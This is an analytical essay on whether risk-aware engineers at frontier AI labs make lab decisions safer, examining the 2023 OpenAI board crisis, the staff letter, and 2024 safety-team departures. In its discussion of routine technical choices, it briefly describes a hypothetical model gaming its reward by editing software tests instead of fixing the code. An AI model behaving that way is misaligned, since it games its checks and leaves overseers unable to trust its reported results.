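# Do risk-aware capabilities staff make frontier AI labs' decisions safer?

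## The claim and the ways it could be true

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train some of the most capable AI models. Some of their staff believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction, yet work on making the models more capable. One defence of that choice is that the labs will build the models anyway, but will build them more carefully if some of their engineers are worried about the risks. The argument is that worried engineers catch dangers in ordinary work, object to reckless plans, persuade their colleagues, and make executives more cautious because they are hard to replace.

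The claim is that risk-aware capabilities staff make frontier labs' decisions safer. "Risk-aware" here describes someone who believes advanced AI could cause catastrophe and wants that belief to affect what the company does. Someone who believes this but never acts on it at work doesn't count.

People join labs for many other reasons, most of which would still hold if the claim were false. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good, lists the skills and connections, the pay and prestige, and the chance to do safety research with models and computing power that outsiders lack. An engineer who spends two years learning to train large models and then moves to a safety nonprofit may well do some good without having changed any decision at the lab. So may one who gives away half their salary.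 Some people also think that one lab is so much more responsible than its rivals that helping it win is good in itself, but on that view the engineer only needs to do good engineering. The claim about decisions is true only if some decision comes out differently because a risk-aware person was there.

Labs make decisions at two levels. Engineers make routine technical choices, such as what data to filter or whether to stop a test, without needing an executive's approval. Leadership, meaning the chief executive, senior executives and the board, makes executive decisions, which cover release dates, safety policies, budgets and military contracts. An engineer can settle a routine choice alone but can only try to persuade others on an executive decision.

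### Capabilities staff and safety staff

The claim is about capabilities staff, the researchers and engineers whose main job is to make models more capable, cheaper or more useful. Safety staff are employees whose main job is to find, measure or reduce the risks of models. A safety researcher who warns about a model is doing that job, so the warning is poor evidence about what worried employees elsewhere in the company achieve.

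The line between the two is blurry, though. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding outputs or actions that score well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score is based on people's preferences. Researchers widely regard this as a safety technique because it makes models do more of what people want. It also helped turn language models into chatbots that companies could sell, and 80,000 Hours concedes that it arguably sped up the whole field.

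For *Anonymous advice*, 80,000 Hours also asked 22 people it considered well informed, and knew to hold a range of views, whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take a job that advances capabilities. Eleven replied. The Portuguese edition, Hilton's *Conselhos anônimos* (2022), is dated October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. The replies are opinions, and none reports a case in which an engineer's presence changed a lab's decision. Because the respondents are anonymous, readers cannot tell which of them were paid by a lab. The replies are still useful because they set out the reasoning on both sides before most of the events that have since tested it.

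Several respondents doubted that the word "capabilities" is very useful for classifying work. Expert 8 thought the distinction between safety and capabilities work was often too fuzzy to act on. Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and robustness (getting a model to behave reliably in unfamiliar conditions), for example, both plausibly advance safety and capability together. Expert 6 preferred to ask whether a project addresses a bottleneck to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Making large models more efficient to train would be a clear example.

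A person's main job is probably the most workable test of whether they count as capabilities staff. The test is hard to apply when engineers and safety researchers sign the same letter, and such a letter is weaker evidence about capabilities staff in particular.

### Four channels of influence

A worried engineer might make a decision safer in four main ways: making routine technical choices, raising concerns, joining others in threatening to quit, and influencing colleagues' norms.

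Staff need the least power to influence routine technical choices. Suppose an engineer is watching a training run in which a model earns reward for passing software tests, and notices that the model has begun to get excellent scores by editing the tests instead of fixing the code. An engineer who worries about deceptive AI might stop the run, repair the reward and write up what happened, while a colleague with a deadline might let it continue. Leadership may never hear about it either way. Expert 11 pointed to a rarer choice of this sort, in which an engineer has an idea that would bring AGI six months closer and has some discretion over whether to tell their employer.

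The difficulty with this channel is that safety and good engineering often require the same decision. A model that cheats on its tests is a bad product, and many engineers with no views about catastrophe would also have stopped the run.

Voice means trying to change an organisation from inside by objecting, petitioning or persuading. For example, an engineer on a release team might write to the executive in charge that the testers have had one week with a new model and need three, and ask colleagues to sign the message. The engineer can't move the release date, so the message works only if the executive is persuaded by the argument, fears the message will leak, or wants to keep the people who signed it.

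The terms "voice" and "exit" come from the economist Albert Hirschman. Exit means leaving an organisation, or threatening to, because of what it does. *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (Hirschman, 1970) treats voice and exit as the two responses open to people who find that a firm, an organisation or a state is getting worse. Leaving is neater, but a departure alone signals to management only that something is wrong. A complaint includes the reason, but is usually more trouble for the complainer. Loyal members are more inclined to stay and push for change.

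Easy exit can also weaken voice, because people tend to leave rather than argue, and those who care most may go first. In one of Hirschman's examples, the parents who care most about quality move their children from a declining public school to private schools, and the public school loses the people who could have explained what was wrong with it. Voice, in his phrase, is then "fatally weakened". For labs this looks like an argument for staying, because if every worried engineer resigns on principle, only people who weren't worried will be left to argue with leadership.

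One weakness of the analogy is that Hirschman's customers and parents did not depend on the failing organisation for a salary. A manager may well treat an employee who complains as disloyal, so loyalty at work can produce silence as easily as protest.

Threatening exit can also strengthen voice if enough people do it together. One resignation would cause a lab only minor trouble, but if thirty of the forty people who know how to run its largest training jobs told the chief executive they would leave over a dropped safety test, they could stop the company's main work, provided they meant it, had somewhere to go and would take a long time to replace. They would also have to agree on what they want, which may be the hardest part. A mass threat worked at OpenAI in November 2023, when staff used one to get their dismissed chief executive back.

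Influence on colleagues' norms is slower. A senior engineer might ask in every code review whether anyone has checked how the change affects the model's honesty. After a year, her colleagues may run the check before she asks. She might also interview job candidates and explain to new hires why the team does the check. Expert 8 put a lot of weight on this channel, and thought that much of the benefit even of safety researchers comes from their influence on norms and organisations rather than from their research. It is also the hardest channel to observe, because teams don't document when they came to think of something as normal.

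### The argument in favour

Two of the survey's respondents came close to arguing for the claim outright. Expert 8 expected that teams outside safety would have to learn and apply the critical safety insights, so it would help to have safety-minded people already on those teams. Expert 8 also thought the downside was small, because one more recruit adds very little to capabilities work that already has billions of dollars and thousands of researchers.

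Expert 10 agreed that speeding up capabilities is bad, all else equal, but thought a single engineer's effect was usually small and not hard to outweigh. Expert 10 advised employees to spend at least 95% of their time at work doing the job well, because criticism is far more powerful coming from a high performer. In the remaining 5%, they should pay attention to what the company is doing, ask for the reasoning and speak up when they are unhappy with it. Expert 10 called employees part of the "conscience" of an organisation and warned them to avoid becoming financially or psychologically unable to leave. The advice implies that someone who is struggling in the job has very little influence.

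Executives may also take a warning more seriously when it comes from capabilities staff. Warning people is a safety specialist's job, so a busy executive can dismiss a specialist's warning as routine. It is harder to dismiss one from the engineer who built the system and would share the credit for releasing it. I see no reason to doubt this, but it is a guess about how executives react, and an executive could just as easily tell a worried engineer to leave safety to the people hired for it. Capabilities staff may also know of projects that the safety team has not seen.

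Roy Bahat argued in *Researchers United?*, a January 2025 Brookings essay, that technical staff have power in AI labs as well as a voice. Bahat is a venture capitalist who says he has invested in AI for more than a decade. An accomplished technologist once told him that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. That number has since grown, but few people can improve on the best models, and standout researchers were receiving $5 million or more a year. Bahat argued that executives have to listen to such people because a lab that loses them may not recover. He added that even fairly new hires can affect which features a team prioritizes and how it tests a new model.

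Bahat also acknowledged that there may be no employee who can stop a release alone, and that leaders control the budgets, which run to hundreds of millions of dollars or more for a single model. He added that some people have resigned after finding they could not change their company's direction, and that others will take their place. He thinks staff would have to organise to use their power, for example by asking for a seat on the board or a formal council that advises executives. He reported that lab employees he spoke to confirmed the essay's main argument and that executives agree in private, but outsiders cannot check this. As an investor in AI, he also has some reason to like the idea that employees can restrain the industry faster than legislators can.

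Leading AI researchers, at least, are still scarce. In January 2026 a group of key employees left Thinking Machines Lab and went back to OpenAI, as Kahn and Goldman reported in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (2026). By August, four of the startup's co-founders had left within a year, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), and Google had just lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Leading researchers can evidently move when they like, but this doesn't show that they use that freedom to demand more caution. The fourth co-founder to leave cited her health and a wish for a more focused job. And a researcher who leaves one frontier lab for another hurts the first company without slowing the industry.

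### The argument against

Expert 3 thought the benefits of being inside a lab were real but far too small. Capabilities were already outpacing safety work, so capabilities work mainly brought disaster closer, and this far outweighed indirect benefits such as a good influence on colleagues. Expert 3 used invented numbers to show why time matters. Suppose a safety problem needs 20 years of work without an AGI to study, or 10 years with one, and humanity has only 5 years between the first AGI and catastrophe. Much of the work then has to happen before AGI arrives, and anything that speeds up its arrival leaves less time to do it. Expert 3 also saw a cultural harm, since each conscientious person who takes the job weakens the message that a general refusal would send.

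This does not contradict the claim, because risk-aware engineers could make a lab's decisions safer and still do more harm than good by helping it build models sooner. Evidence about decisions can show whether the benefit exists, but whether it outweighs the harm depends on how dangerous one thinks the technology is and how much one engineer speeds it up.

Two of the arguments in favour are also hard to apply to the same person. Experts 8 and 10 thought the harm small because one more engineer adds little, and Bahat thought staff powerful because so few people could replace them. A star researcher has leverage but, as Expert 9 pointed out, may single-handedly account for a large share of progress, while a junior engineer does little harm but has little leverage. The most promising answer makes the claim depend on staff acting together, since a lab that could replace a hundred people one at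 a time may be unable to replace them all at once.

For someone who plans to lobby from inside a lab for work on catastrophic risk, Expert 4 leaned in favour of a capabilities job if it was very senior and against it if it was junior. Faster AI progress also leaves junior people less time to reach a position of influence.

80,000 Hours' career advice has moved in the same direction. In 2023 it listed the possibility of shaping a lab's approach to governance, security and standards among the main attractions of working at one, though it warned that people who were not very senior would probably influence few specific decisions. When it revised its guide in August 2024, it dropped that item. It told readers that a wish to influence culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to take a job, and that complaints, whistleblowing or resignation would in many cases make no difference.

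Another worry is that working at a lab changes the engineer's views about risk. Expert 1 had noticed that people at capabilities labs tend to believe, or come to believe, that making AI safe will be fairly easy, and attributed much of this to motivated reasoning and social conformity. Expert 4 described how it might happen. Someone joins OpenAI or DeepMind to learn, makes friends there, comes to admire the systems, and ends up saying that the risk is overblown without ever having met an argument that would have persuaded them at the start. Labs also pay partly in equity, which gives employees a financial reason to take the same view, because it ties their wealth to the company's value. Defenders reply that the engineer also influences the lab a little, which is no doubt true, but the engineer is one newcomer among hundreds of colleagues.

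*Several promising software engineers have asked me* rejects the claim most bluntly, and admits difficulty in even stating the case for steering a lab from inside. An insider would have to win a position of influence, avoid being captured, push the whole organisation against its economic incentives, and then survive the backlash for long enough to matter. The essay argues that people have already tried this and failed because of those incentives, and cites the many safety-focused employees who left OpenAI. Those departures suggest that some insiders failed to get what they wanted, but they cannot show what OpenAI would have done if those people had never worked there.

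### What to ask of each case

Both sides can explain almost any outcome. When a lab acts cautiously, believers credit its risk-aware staff, and sceptics reply that the lab would have done so anyway. When a lab acts recklessly, sceptics conclude that these staff are powerless, and believers answer that it would have been worse without them. Getting further requires examining particular decisions and asking the same questions about each one.

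1. What did the objectors want? Staff can win a fight that has nothing to do with catastrophic risk, and a victory over pay or over who runs the company is evidence of power only.
2. What jobs did they hold? A protest by safety researchers, or by sales staff, bears only indirectly on the claim about capabilities staff.
3. What power did they have? They might have had the authority to make the choice themselves, the ear of an executive, a credible threat to leave, or just a signature on a petition.
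4. What did leadership do? A changed contract or a delayed release counts for more than a meeting or a sympathetic message, and a concession that leadership withdraws a year later counts for less.
5. What would have happened anyway? This is the counterfactual: the decision that the company would have made if the risk-aware staff had not been there. Regulators, customers, journalists, courts and rivals all press on labs too, and executives sometimes want the cautious option for reasons of their own. The evidence for staff influence is best when leadership had settled on one course, staff objected, nothing else changed, and leadership then took another.

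## The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly every employee then threatened to leave, and Altman had his job back within five days. The staff plainly had power that week, but it is much less clear that they used it to make the company safer.

Several of the people involved have since described the episode under oath in Musk v. Altman, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, had sued the company in 2024 for abandoning its nonprofit mission. The jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed the case, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Jurors never reached the merits, according to Gulf News' *Case adds to recent legal setbacks and settlements for mega-billionaire* (2026), so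 there was no ruling on whose account was right.

### From dismissal to reinstatement

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and in 2019 created a for-profit subsidiary, which raised $13 billion from Microsoft in three deals, according to trial coverage by Piedmont Exedra (2026), a local news site. The nonprofit's board still controlled the whole organisation, so on paper nobody had more power to restrain Altman. Because a nonprofit has no owners, the board's duty was to the mission of developing AI for the benefit of humanity. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers hired as an expert, testified that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is one of such a board's most important responsibilities, and that directors may properly dismiss a chief executive who isn't advancing the mission. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, said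 she had believed at the time that the structure would withstand pressure from investors, Piedmont Exedra reported.

By November 2023 the board had six directors. Two were Altman and the chairman, Greg Brockman, who was also OpenAI's president. The other four were McCauley, Ilya Sutskever (a co-founder and the company's chief scientist), Adam D'Angelo (chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora) and Helen Toner (an AI policy expert at Georgetown University). Three more directors had stepped down earlier in the year, and the rest could not agree on replacements, according to Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet*. This gave the four besides Altman and Brockman a majority if they all agreed.

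On Friday 17 November, OpenAI's board voted 4–0 to fire Altman. It also removed Brockman as a director, and he quit the company. The only reason it gave publicly was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

The four directors had moved quickly because they expected Altman to muster enormous resources against them if he found out, Platformer reported, but they had not planned for the aftermath. Altman and Brockman spent the weekend negotiating to return. McCauley testified that directors heard the two men were also phoning employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup". Thrive Capital and other investors pushed for Altman's return. The directors spoke to Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI, as Sutskever confirmed in testimony covered in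 Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). The merger did not happen. Late on Sunday the board turned Altman down and hired Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, as interim chief executive.

At about 3 a.m. on Monday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman, Brockman and colleagues would join Microsoft to run a new AI research group. About five hours later, according to the timeline in *The interested normie's guide to OpenAI drama*, Sutskever posted that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions, and the staff published their letter at around the same time.

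The signers told the directors that they were "incapable of overseeing OpenAI", in the text published in Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). They wrote that they "may choose to resign" and follow Altman to Microsoft, which had assured them there were jobs for everyone. They would do so "imminently" unless three things happened:

- every current director resigned
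- the board appointed two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd"
- the board reinstated Altman and Brockman

Nothing on this list concerned testing, release decisions or model safety. Sutskever signed the letter three days after voting to dismiss Altman, and by signing he called for his own removal from the board.

On Monday night the other three directors were still refusing to give way and were ready to find out whether employees would really quit, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, a Financial Times story. On Tuesday they agreed to a deal. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats. D'Angelo stayed on the board, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left it. Taylor, a former chair of Twitter's board, joined along with Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. The new board was to commission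 an independent investigation, and the outgoing directors would have some say over further appointments. Altman's side had first wanted every director gone, so the board won something by holding out. The signers got their main demand and most of the others.

### How many people signed

Published counts of the signatures range from about 500 to 747, mostly because reporters counted at different times on the same day. On Monday morning, the journalist Kara Swisher posted that 505 of 700 employees had signed. Engadget cited a Bloomberg report of more than 700 signatures out of about 770 by the afternoon, and Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* put the share at more than 95% by mid-afternoon. People with direct knowledge told the Financial Times that the count was 747 out of 770 by the end of Monday.

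The total of 700 in the morning reports was probably a rounded or outdated headcount, since OpenAI can't have hired 70 people in a few hours. Taking 770 as the total throughout, the share of staff who had signed rose from about two thirds in the morning to 97% by night, when 23 people had not signed. About 240 people signed after most of their colleagues already had, which matters when interpreting their signatures.

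### Why the board acted

Toner has given the fullest explanation. In a May 2024 podcast interview, she denied that a technical advance had frightened the directors, according to *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024). She said Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and sometimes lied outright. The directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. PYMNTS reported that she also said he gave them inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes on several occasions. In October 2023 she had co-written a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's, and she said Altman responded by lying to other directors to get her off the board. She said all four directors who fired him had concluded that they could not believe what he told them.

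The testimony of 2026 largely agrees with this. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Toner told the court there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. McCauley described "buckets of concerns", repeated crises stemming from Altman's behaviour, and a culture in which other people had begun to copy his dishonesty. Sutskever said he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. At the request of other directors, he had written a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment "not conducive" to safe artificial general intelligence.

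Some of the grievances did involve safety. OpenAI had an internal safety board to review new models before release. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in the newsletter issue *OpenAI #16* that someone at Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the board's approval, and that Altman did not tell the directors. Murati testified that Altman once told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. When asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Under Threat of Perjury*. Musk's lawyers contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. Sutskever's memo covered the matter, but he admitted in an earlier deposition that he did not know whether the model had been reviewed and that he had relied on what Murati told him.

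Even these complaints are mainly about information. The directors relied on the chief executive to tell them about safety reviews, and they believed he was not telling them the truth. They did not claim that the Indian test had hurt anyone or that GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous. Schizer likewise testified at the trial that a board could not accept a chief executive releasing a model unreviewed and lying about it, even if the model turned out to be safe. A board that cannot trust its chief executive cannot tell which products are dangerous, so a safety-minded board can reasonably insist on candour. But it is harder to rally a workforce around candour than around a specific hazard.

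Reuters reported that week that several researchers had written to the board to warn of a powerful discovery that could threaten humanity, and The Information reported that some staff were worried about a model called Q*, which could solve basic maths problems. Platformer, however, reported that the board never received a letter about Q*. If researchers had sent such a letter and the board had acted on it, this would be a strong example of risk-aware staff changing an executive decision.

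Altman denies being dishonest, and told the jury that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". He also testified that he had not been trying to deceive the board and felt bad about the "misunderstandings", California Insider reported. Taylor, by then the chair of OpenAI's board, said in 2024 that the independent review had found the dismissal was not based on concerns about product safety. This fits Toner's statement that there was no single alarming product, but doesn't resolve her complaint about what the board was told. OpenAI never released a report of the review, and Mowshowitz calls the review "mostly fake".

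### Why almost everyone signed

A signature on the letter demanding Altman's return is poor evidence of what the signer thought of him. Loyalty is the most obvious explanation for the signatures. Employees posted "OpenAI is nothing without its people" in unison on Monday morning, and Platformer called their near-unanimous support for their chief executive all but unheard of in Silicon Valley. But two of the best-known signers, Sutskever and Murati, cannot have been acting out of trust in him. Sutskever had just written a 52-page memo about Altman's lying, and by his account most or all of its screenshots came from Murati.

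The board's failure to explain itself was probably an important reason staff signed the letter. The directors had given them a single sentence about candour, while Altman and Brockman had given the other side in calls. *The OpenAI saga is far from over* (Shontell, 2023) reports that the signers complained in the letter about the lack of a clear reason. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, likewise attributes the failure of the firing to the directors not persuading executives and employees that Altman had to go. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, which may be why nobody had prepared a case for them.

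Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff in a memo that the dismissal resulted from "a breakdown in communication" and had nothing to do with the company's safety practices. After becoming interim chief executive, Shear posted that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. Employees who believed both statements had no reason to think that supporting the board was the cautious choice, even if they cared only about catastrophic risk.

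Employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back. Outside investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy shares from staff in a tender offer that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The sale was due to close at the start of December, and the buyers had not yet wired the money. Shontell wrote that without Altman the deal was "as good as dead". She also understood that one of the venture capital firms invested in OpenAI had helped to draft the letter. If so, the letter came partly from investors, who stood to lose even more than the employees did.

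Ordinary staff also had large sums at stake. According to Sohail's *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft*, which summarises Business Insider's reporting, a typical equity package was worth $2 million over four years, on top of a salary that usually started at $300,000. One employee said Altman was not the best chief executive but that millions of dollars were at stake. Microsoft had promised to match pay, but only verbally, and staff doubted that it would make up for the lost equity. A former employee called the threat to move there a bluff. This testimony is anonymous and second-hand, so it cannot show how many people thought this way. But it fits the incentives, because signers who wanted to protect their shares needed Altman back at OpenAI and would have lost by following him to Microsoft.

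Some employees also told Business Insider that they had felt pressure to sign. This is plausible, because signatures came in so quickly that by Monday afternoon anyone who had not signed was in a small minority. The chief technology officer and chief scientist had signed, and the former chief executive might return within days. The Financial Times reported that Sutskever had also come under growing pressure from staff over the weekend to change sides.

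The last explanation is that staff feared for OpenAI's work if the company collapsed and Microsoft absorbed them. Sutskever testified that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed, and called his reversal "a Hail Mary". He also testified that he was not worried about losing his own equity, which was worth about $7 billion by May 2026. Employees might also have feared that Microsoft would care less about safety than OpenAI did. Someone with that fear could still reasonably sign a threat to move to Microsoft if they expected the board to give in, because then everyone would stay at OpenAI.

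Sutskever gave this explanation two and a half years later, and people tend to remember their better motives. Still, fear for the company is a plausible reason to have signed. By Monday the choice looked like one between Altman at OpenAI and Altman at Microsoft, and no longer like one between a reckless chief executive and a careful board. A person very worried about AI could sign in good conscience if they saw the choice that way.

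It isn't possible to say how much each motive contributed, since they all led to the same signature and many people no doubt had several. But the number of signatures shows that employees who worried about catastrophe signed too. Suppose that one employee in five, or about 154 people, was risk-aware. Even if all 23 people who didn't sign came from that group, 131 of its members signed, which is 85%. Unless OpenAI had very few risk-aware employees, most of them signed, alongside colleagues who thought the subject was silly.

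### What the staff changed

The letter very probably changed the outcome. By Sunday night, the board had already refused to reinstate Altman despite appeals from him and OpenAI's investors. Two days later, after the staff letter, it agreed to bring him back.

But other things also changed in those two days. Investors were exploring legal action. Customers were approaching Anthropic and another AI company, Cohere, in case OpenAI collapsed, and rivals were trying to hire its researchers. Most importantly, Microsoft had offered every employee a job, which made the threat of a mass exit credible. Without that offer, 747 people would have had to find work separately, and the board might reasonably have expected most of them to stay. Nadella testified that he wanted to protect Microsoft's investment. So the staff's power depended partly on a large company that wanted the same thing they did, and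 it's hard to imagine Microsoft making a similar offer to employees who were demanding that OpenAI delay a profitable model.

The threat may also have been partly a bluff, but it could work even if the directors doubted that all 747 signers would leave. If a few hundred had left, including the people who ran the largest training jobs, the board might have had little of the company left to govern. This supports Bahat's argument that a lab cannot withstand losing its technical staff all at once. But the signers came from across the company, so we cannot tell from the letter what the capabilities staff could have done alone.

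The signers used this power to bring back a chief executive by forcing out three of the four directors who had tried to hold him to account, which is a problem for the claim that risk-aware staff make labs safer. Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee who was at OpenAI that week, testified that she was concerned the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones, Piedmont Exedra reported. She left about a year later, when OpenAI dissolved her team. The letter would also probably have succeeded without its risk-aware signers, because the 505 people who had signed by Monday morning were already most of the company.

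Sutskever comes much closer to the person the claim describes. He was a leading capabilities researcher, he thought controlling very powerful AI was the company's most important long-term work, and he acted on his worries about its leadership. Toner testified that the board's move against Altman began when Sutskever confided in her. His vote also gave the four directors their majority. The dismissal probably would not have happened if a less worried chief scientist had held his seat. A risk-aware insider did change an executive decision in this case, but the change lasted five days, and he used a director's vote, which almost no engineer has.

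Altman's dismissal didn't last, partly because the directors were not all willing to lose the company. Sutskever recalled a meeting that weekend at which executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that letting this happen would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied, as he remembered it, that it would be consistent with the mission. Legally she had a point, since the nonprofit existed to benefit humanity and not to preserve a company. But Sutskever did not agree that things had come to that, and the employees had their jobs, shares and years of work at stake. A board has little practical power to dismiss a chief executive if the staff will leave with him and the directors cannot accept losing them.

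Toner and McCauley concluded from this, in a 2024 article for The Economist, that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They may be right, but they had lost and had some reason to blame the incentives more than their own handling of the dispute. Platformer blamed the board's defeat on its silence. Nobody told the staff before they signed that Altman, according to his own chief technology officer, had misled her about a safety review. Some might have hesitated if they had known, but many would surely have signed anyway with $86 billion of company value at stake.

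## OpenAI in 2024: closed safety teams and exit agreements

In the year after Altman's return, OpenAI's leadership clashed twice with people who worried about catastrophic AI risk. Safety researchers wanted the computing power the company had promised them and did not get it. Former employees objected to exit agreements under which they could lose their shares if they criticised the company, and leadership conceded within a week of the first news report.

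### The promise of 20%

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems far more intelligent than themselves. Sutskever and Jan Leike, a longtime OpenAI researcher, led the team. Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of its first members, told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that the team was looking for a successor to reinforcement learning from human feedback, because people could not reliably judge a million lines of code written by a system much smarter than they are.

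OpenAI promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the processing power of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the company never kept the promise. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it received far less than 20%, allocated through the ordinary quarterly budget, and that leadership routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals. Murati, the source of much of the evidence against Altman, was among those involved in the decisions. An executive can evidently care about being misled on safety and still refuse the safety team's requests for chips when they are scarce.

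The pledge's wording made it hard to enforce. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team got only about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. That would technically have kept OpenAI on track under the slowest schedule. But Aschenbrenner said the company used the pledge to recruit many of the team, and it is hard to believe that any of them joined expecting only 1%. He also said leadership decided not to keep the commitment.

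Five of Kahn's sources said the team's shortage of chips got worse after the fight over Altman in November 2023, while one said the team had been short from the start. Sutskever never went back to work after Altman's return, and the sources said he had been the only person on the team with enough influence to argue for its share. This is some evidence for the claim, because it suggests a famous capabilities researcher could win resources for safety that other people could not. But if the team was already short of chips in the summer of 2023, when Sutskever was chief scientist and a director, even he was not winning it much.

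### Leike's resignation and the closed teams

Sutskever and Leike both left in mid-May 2024. On 17 May, Leike, who had co-led the safety team, posted that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get compute for crucial research. He ended by asking OpenAI's employees, including those who build its products, to make the change he had been unable to make: "I believe you can 'ship' the cultural change that's needed" (quoted in Fortune by Goldman, 2024).

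OpenAI told the roughly 25 people still on the team that it was disbanding them and moving them to other jobs. Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and said that safety work had to keep improving to match the stakes of each new model. They also described an approach with much more testing of models in development and less theorising about how to make future ones safe. This approach is reasonable, since researchers may well learn more from systems that exist, but it doesn't explain why leadership gave too few resources to a team whose work it had called vital ten months earlier.

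In late 2024, OpenAI closed another team, AGI Readiness, which studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. The team worried particularly about a few companies controlling most of the world's AI capability. Miles Brundage, the company's senior adviser on AGI readiness, left in October. Rosie Campbell, a team member, testified in 2026 that the team could look for other jobs at OpenAI but that she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, Piedmont Exedra reported. She told the court that OpenAI's mission would be difficult to achieve without such work.

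By August 2024, nearly half of OpenAI's long-term safety researchers had left, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who resigned that April. He told Goldman, in *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024), that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained. This is one former employee's count, made four months after he left. Without a turnover figure for the rest of the company, it is hard to say how unusual the losses were. OpenAI did not dispute the number and responded that it was proud of its safety record.

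According to a New York Times report quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, Kokotajlo first tried to persuade Altman, telling him in 2023 that the company should "pivot to safety". He said Altman claimed to agree but changed little. Kokotajlo told Goldman that the later departures were not coordinated and that people were "individually giving up". When staff threatened to leave all at once over a single demand in November 2023, the board had to respond, but the safety researchers left one at a time over several months, so leadership never had to bargain with them.

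### Aschenbrenner's dismissal

OpenAI had fired one member of the Superalignment team before the team closed. In spring 2024, Woo and Palazzolo reported in The Information that the company had fired Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. Izmailov worked on reasoning and had spent time on the safety team. The reporters could not determine what either man had leaked.

Aschenbrenner gave Patel his account that June. He said he wrote a memo in 2023 arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign agents from stealing its algorithmic secrets or its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Colleagues and a couple of leaders mostly called it helpful. A few weeks later, the company had a major security incident, and he sent the memo to some of the directors. The board apparently pressed leadership about security, and leadership was angry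 that he had gone to the board. Human resources gave him a formal warning and told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive.

In 2024 a lawyer questioned Aschenbrenner about his views on AGI, his team's loyalty to the company, and what he had done during the November crisis. OpenAI went through his files and found that he had sent a planning document on safety and security to three outside researchers for comment. When he asked what was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner said colleagues shared ideas this way all the time. He also said OpenAI told him it was firing him rather than warning him again because it had already warned him over the memo.

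His defence on the leak is fairly convincing, because OpenAI's public pledge of July 2023 had already set a four-year horizon, ending in 2027. Only his word supports the rest of his account, and he admits that he could have been more diplomatic. Futurism reported that OpenAI told Business Insider it shared his "commitment to building safe AGI" but disagreed with how he described its work. That statement does not settle whether OpenAI fired him because of the memo, and the company did not respond to Transformer for its article *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*.

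If Aschenbrenner's account is right, his objection worked briefly. The directors read the memo and raised the problem with executives, as a board should. He then suffered for it, and his colleagues could see this. Still, we can learn little about catastrophic risk in particular from his case, because even a lab that cared only about profit would want to stop foreign spies from copying its models.

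### The exit agreements

OpenAI offered Aschenbrenner equity worth close to a million dollars if he signed an exit agreement, and he refused. His first shares were about to vest, or become his to keep. Longer-serving employees faced a harsher choice, because the company threatened to take shares that had already vested.

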